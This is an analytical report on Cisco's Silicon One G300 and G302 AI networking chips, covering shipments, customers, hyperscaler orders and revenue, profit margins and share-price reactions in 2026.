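*AI Cluster Networking, Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists Nvidia, Broadcom, Arista, Cisco and Celestica as the companies behind the switches that connect AI GPUs. Their revenue figures are hard to compare because the companies sell different parts of the same network.

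Nvidia's networking revenue covers much more than the switches that compete with the G300. It includes Ethernet, InfiniBand, NICs, cables and NVLink, which connects GPUs within a rack. Broadcom's AI revenue comes from both network chips and custom AI processors. Wheatley (2026), in *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips*, linked the company's strong September results to demand for those processors, so growth in its AI revenue does not necessarily mean it is selling more switch chips.

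Market shares also depend on whether a research firm counts chips or finished switches. Suppose three cloud companies each buy 1,000 switches. One buys them from Cisco for $100,000 each, with Cisco's chips inside. Another pays Arista the same price for switches with Broadcom chips. The third pays a contract manufacturer $60,000 each, also with Broadcom chips. The shares would be:

| | Cisco | Broadcom | Arista | Contract manufacturer |
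|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from finished switches | 38% | – | 38% | 23% |
| Number of switch chips | 33% | 67% | – | – |

Broadcom supplies two thirds of the chips in this market but doesn't appear in the revenue from finished switches. Adding its chip sales to the switch makers' revenue would count the same chips twice. Sean points out that customers order the chip before they accept the finished switch, so Broadcom's sales can rise some time before those of the companies that build switches with its chips.

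## Shipments, orders and revenue since the launch

Cisco said on 12 October that the first G300 systems were shipping, meeting the second-half 2026 date it had promised in February. Its AI sales have grown much faster than it forecast, but almost all the reported orders and revenue date from before the G300 reached customers.

### How many systems are shipping

Reports of the October announcement differ on how far along the chip is. Narcisi wrote that the "first systems" were shipping, while Wheatley wrote that the chip was shipping "at volume", alongside systems with the P200. ServerNews' *Cisco представила чип-коммутатор Silicon One G302 с пропускной способностью 51,2 Тбит/с* (2026) described trial shipments. AiSeek's *Cisco Advances High-Speed Data Center Silicon to 102.4T and Expands Quantum Networking* (2026), an automated summary of Cisco's release, mentions both first deliveries of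 systems and samples of the chip.

Three of these accounts are consistent because Cisco sells the G300 both in finished switches and as a chip. The switches had begun to reach customers, while companies that build their own were receiving chip samples to test. Wheatley's "at volume" is hard to reconcile with samples, but Wheatley may have been thinking of the P200, which large cloud companies were already using in production, according to AiSeek. It is therefore more likely that G300 deliveries were at an early stage.

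Hyperscalers that design their own hardware still need time to turn G300 samples into a working network. Broadcom took about nine months to go from Tomahawk 6 samples to volume shipments. If Cisco takes as long, it will start shipping the G300 in volume as a separate chip in about July 2027.

### The smaller G302

Cisco also introduced the G302 in October and plans to ship it before the end of 2026. It handles 51.2 Tbps, half as much as the G300, over lanes of the same speed. That is enough for 256 ports of 200 Gbps, or 32 sockets for 1.6 Tbps modules. Cisco's older G200 has the same capacity but uses twice as many lanes, each half as fast.

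The G302 is for top-of-rack switches, which connect the machines in one rack to the rest of the data center. Cisco designed it for front-end networks, which link servers to storage and users. GPUs usually exchange training data over a separate back-end network.

A front-end switch often needs less capacity. Suppose a rack has 18 servers, each with an 800 Gbps front-end connection. The servers need 14.4 Tbps, and the links out of the rack need another 14.4 Tbps to keep up. The total of 28.8 Tbps would use 56% of a G302's capacity but only 28% of a G300's.

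Cisco calls the G302 the first 1.6 Tbps top-of-rack chip designed for front-end networks. The claim is narrow because the G300 and the Tomahawk 6 also have 200 Gbps lanes. The G302 mainly offers the same port speed in a smaller chip. Like the G300, it is programmable, so an operator could use the same new functions in networks built on either chip.

### Who has bought the G300

Cisco does not appear to have named any customer using the G300 by early December 2026. The praise in its February press release came from analysts.

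The P200's customers are better documented. When Cisco launched the chip in October 2025, the press release included statements from Microsoft and Alibaba. Dave Maltz, who runs networking for Microsoft's Azure cloud, welcomed it for giving "more options in this space". According to AiSeek, a year later Microsoft was using P200 hardware in production and Alibaba had deployed P200 routers at scale.

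Maltz also said that the common design of Silicon One chips had made it easier for Microsoft to use them in more parts of its network, including AI. That could help the G300, but his statement does not commit Microsoft to buying the chip, and Microsoft is also one of the first customers for Nvidia's Spectrum-6.

On 31 August, Cisco (2026) announced that the Saudi company HUMAIN was serving customers from a cluster of AMD GPUs with a "Silicon One-based" network. The network probably uses an older chip such as the G200 rather than the G300, because the cluster was running six weeks before Cisco announced the first G300 shipments.

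### Orders and revenue

Cisco's fiscal 2026 ended on 25 July 2026, according to Millward's *Cisco Q4 Earnings* (2026), and the first quarter of fiscal 2027 ended on 24 October.

In its August results, Cisco (2026) reported $9.3 billion in AI infrastructure orders from hyperscalers for fiscal 2026, including $4 billion in the last quarter. It had taken $1.3 billion in the first quarter, according to AllMind's *Q1 2026 Cisco Systems Inc Earnings Call*, which leaves about $4 billion for the two quarters in between:

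| Part of fiscal 2026 | AI orders from hyperscalers |
|---|---|
| First quarter (to October 2025) | $1.3 billion |
| Second and third quarters (to April 2026) | about $4.0 billion |
| Fourth quarter (to July 2026) | $4.0 billion |
| Whole year | $9.3 billion |

After the first quarter, Cisco forecast more than $4 billion in orders for the year, according to Finviz's *Cisco Introduces G300 Chip For AI Data Centers*. Samik Chatterjee, an analyst at JPMorgan, called that a "minimum-level target", and the final total was more than twice that amount.

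Revenue for the year was about $4 billion, less than orders. An order is a customer's commitment to buy, while a company generally records revenue when it delivers the product. For example, if a cloud company ordered $100 million of switches in June 2026 and Cisco delivered them in September, the order would count toward fiscal 2026, but the revenue would fall in fiscal 2027.

Cisco has raised its revenue forecasts several times:

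- In November 2025, it expected about $3 billion from hyperscalers in fiscal 2026, as Lightwave's *Cisco’s CEO says it expects to see $3B in AI hyperscaler infrastructure* reported. The result was about $4 billion.
- In August 2026, it forecast $7.5 billion for fiscal 2027.
- In November, it raised that forecast to $9 billion, or 12% of the company's revenue, according to Narcisi (2026), in *Cisco CEO Sees 'Multi-Billion-Dollar Networking Super Cycle' As Agentic AI Demand Surges*.

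The orders already placed make the $9 billion plausible. Orders exceeded revenue by about $5.3 billion in fiscal 2026. If customers cancel none of that $5.3 billion and Cisco delivers all of it in fiscal 2027, only about $3.7 billion has to come from newer orders. Hyperscalers ordered more than that in the last quarter of fiscal 2026 alone.

The forecast therefore depends at least as much on how quickly Cisco can build and deliver the equipment as on new demand. A large backlog can mean that parts are scarce or that customers want delivery later, when their buildings and GPUs are ready. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

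### Why the totals say little about the G300

Hyperscalers placed all of the $9.3 billion in orders at least 11 weeks before Cisco announced the first G300 shipments. Some may have ordered G300 systems in advance, but fiscal 2026 revenue must have come almost entirely from other products. The next quarter ended 12 days after the announcement, so the G300 can't have added much to that quarter's revenue either.

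The totals also combine very different products. In November 2025, Cisco described the first quarter's $1.3 billion in orders as "balanced" between Silicon One systems and optics. An even split would mean about $650 million for each. At the same ratio, systems would account for about $4.7 billion of the year's orders, including the P200 and older chips such as the G200 as well as any early G300 orders.

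Much of the optics business is separate from the G300. On the same earnings call, Cisco reported strong demand for coherent modules from Acacia, its optics subsidiary, and said all hyperscalers now bought them. Coherent modules carry data over long distances, for example between data centers, and also work with other companies' switches, so a customer could add a lot to Cisco's AI orders without buying any of its switch chips.

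The totals cover only hyperscalers, leaving out neoclouds, enterprises and government-backed clouds, which Cisco also wants as G300 customers. In late 2025, Cisco put its potential AI deals with neoclouds and enterprises at about $2 billion, but these are less certain than orders.

Even large G300 sales might be hard to detect in these figures. At an assumed $100,000 per switch, the 750 switches in Cisco's 128,000-GPU example would cost $75 million, less than 1% of the $9 billion forecast. A four-plane network for the same number of GPUs would need 3,000 switches, which would cost $300 million, or about 3% of the forecast. Optical modules would add to both sums, but Cisco would have to win orders for several clusters of this size before the G300 had much effect on the total.

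### Growth outside AI

AI accounts for only part of Cisco's recent growth. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, the company's total revenue rose 24% to $18.5 billion. Networking revenue rose 43% to $11.1 billion. That increase of about $3.3 billion made up more than 90% of total growth.

The $9 billion forecast for hyperscalers would average $2.25 billion per quarter, $1.25 billion more than the fiscal 2026 average. That difference is well under half of the increase in networking revenue. Many ordinary companies are also replacing old office switches, routers and wireless equipment. Cisco's product orders grew 35% in the last quarter of fiscal 2026, or 25% excluding hyperscalers.

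Growth in networking orders slowed from 40% in that quarter to 28% in the next. Revenue can keep growing faster than orders only for a while, as Cisco delivers what customers ordered earlier.

### Profit margins and component costs

Selling more hardware has not hurt Cisco's overall profitability so far. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cisco Q1 2027* (2026) puts its operating margin, the share of revenue left after production and running costs, at a record 37.8% in the October quarter, up from 34.4% a year earlier (Cisco, 2025). Both figures exclude certain costs, such as share-based pay.

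In dollars, operating profit rose from about $5.1 billion to $7 billion. Cisco therefore kept about half of its additional revenue as operating profit.

Cisco's record operating margin does not show that each switch became more profitable. Gross margin is a better measure of that because it subtracts only the cost of producing what a company sells, including components such as memory and lasers. In the October quarter of 2025, Cisco's gross margin was 68.1% and its running costs were 33.7% of revenue, or about $5 billion. If those costs had stayed the same while revenue grew, they would have fallen to 27% of revenue a year later. Cisco could then have reached its record operating margin even if its gross margin had fallen to 65%.

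More expensive components could therefore have reduced the profit on each product without lowering the operating margin. A shift toward hardware could have the same effect, since software usually costs less to supply. Subscriptions usually make up about half of Cisco's revenue, but they fell to 44% in the October quarter. Chuck Robbins attributed the drop to a "hardware explosion" in recent years.

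### The share price

Investors barely reacted to the launch. Cisco's shares were up 0.25% at $87.00 before the market opened on 10 February, already close to their highest price in a year. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *Cisco Live EMEA* (2026) reported that the stock had reached an all-time high.

By the November results, Cisco's shares were at about $101, roughly a third higher than at the start of the year, while the Nasdaq index had risen about 9%. That implies a January share price of about $75, so almost half of the year's gain came before Cisco announced the G300.

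Cisco's shares moved little after the November results, even though revenue and profit both beat forecasts. The shares were flat in late trading, according to Wheatley's *Cisco beats expectations, lifts guidance and forecasts AI infrastructure revenue to double* (2026), while Narcisi reported a rise of 1.24% to $102.01. EconoTimes' *Cisco Posts $1.40 Adjusted EPS* (2026) reported that Cisco forecast earnings of $1.34 to $1.36 per share for the next quarter, slightly below the $1.40 it had just reported.

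Some of the doubts were about the whole industry. Wheatley reported that investors feared data center construction would slow after the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections, and that higher borrowing costs would hurt debt-financed projects. Morgan Stanley had cut its rating on Cisco from Overweight to Equal-Weight a week before the results, which means it no longer expected the company to do better than comparable stocks (EconoTimes' *Cisco's Fiscal First-Quarter Results Were Scheduled for Nov. 12* (2026)).

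Robbins disagrees that growth is near its peak. In August, he cited AI construction, security upgrades prompted by Anthropic's Mythos model, and preparations for quantum computing. In November, he said the industry was in the "very early stages" of a networking boom that would last several years. Cisco's backlog supports that view for the next few quarters. Beyond that, the G300's sales will depend on whether cloud companies keep building data centers at this pace, since any delay in construction also delays switch purchases.
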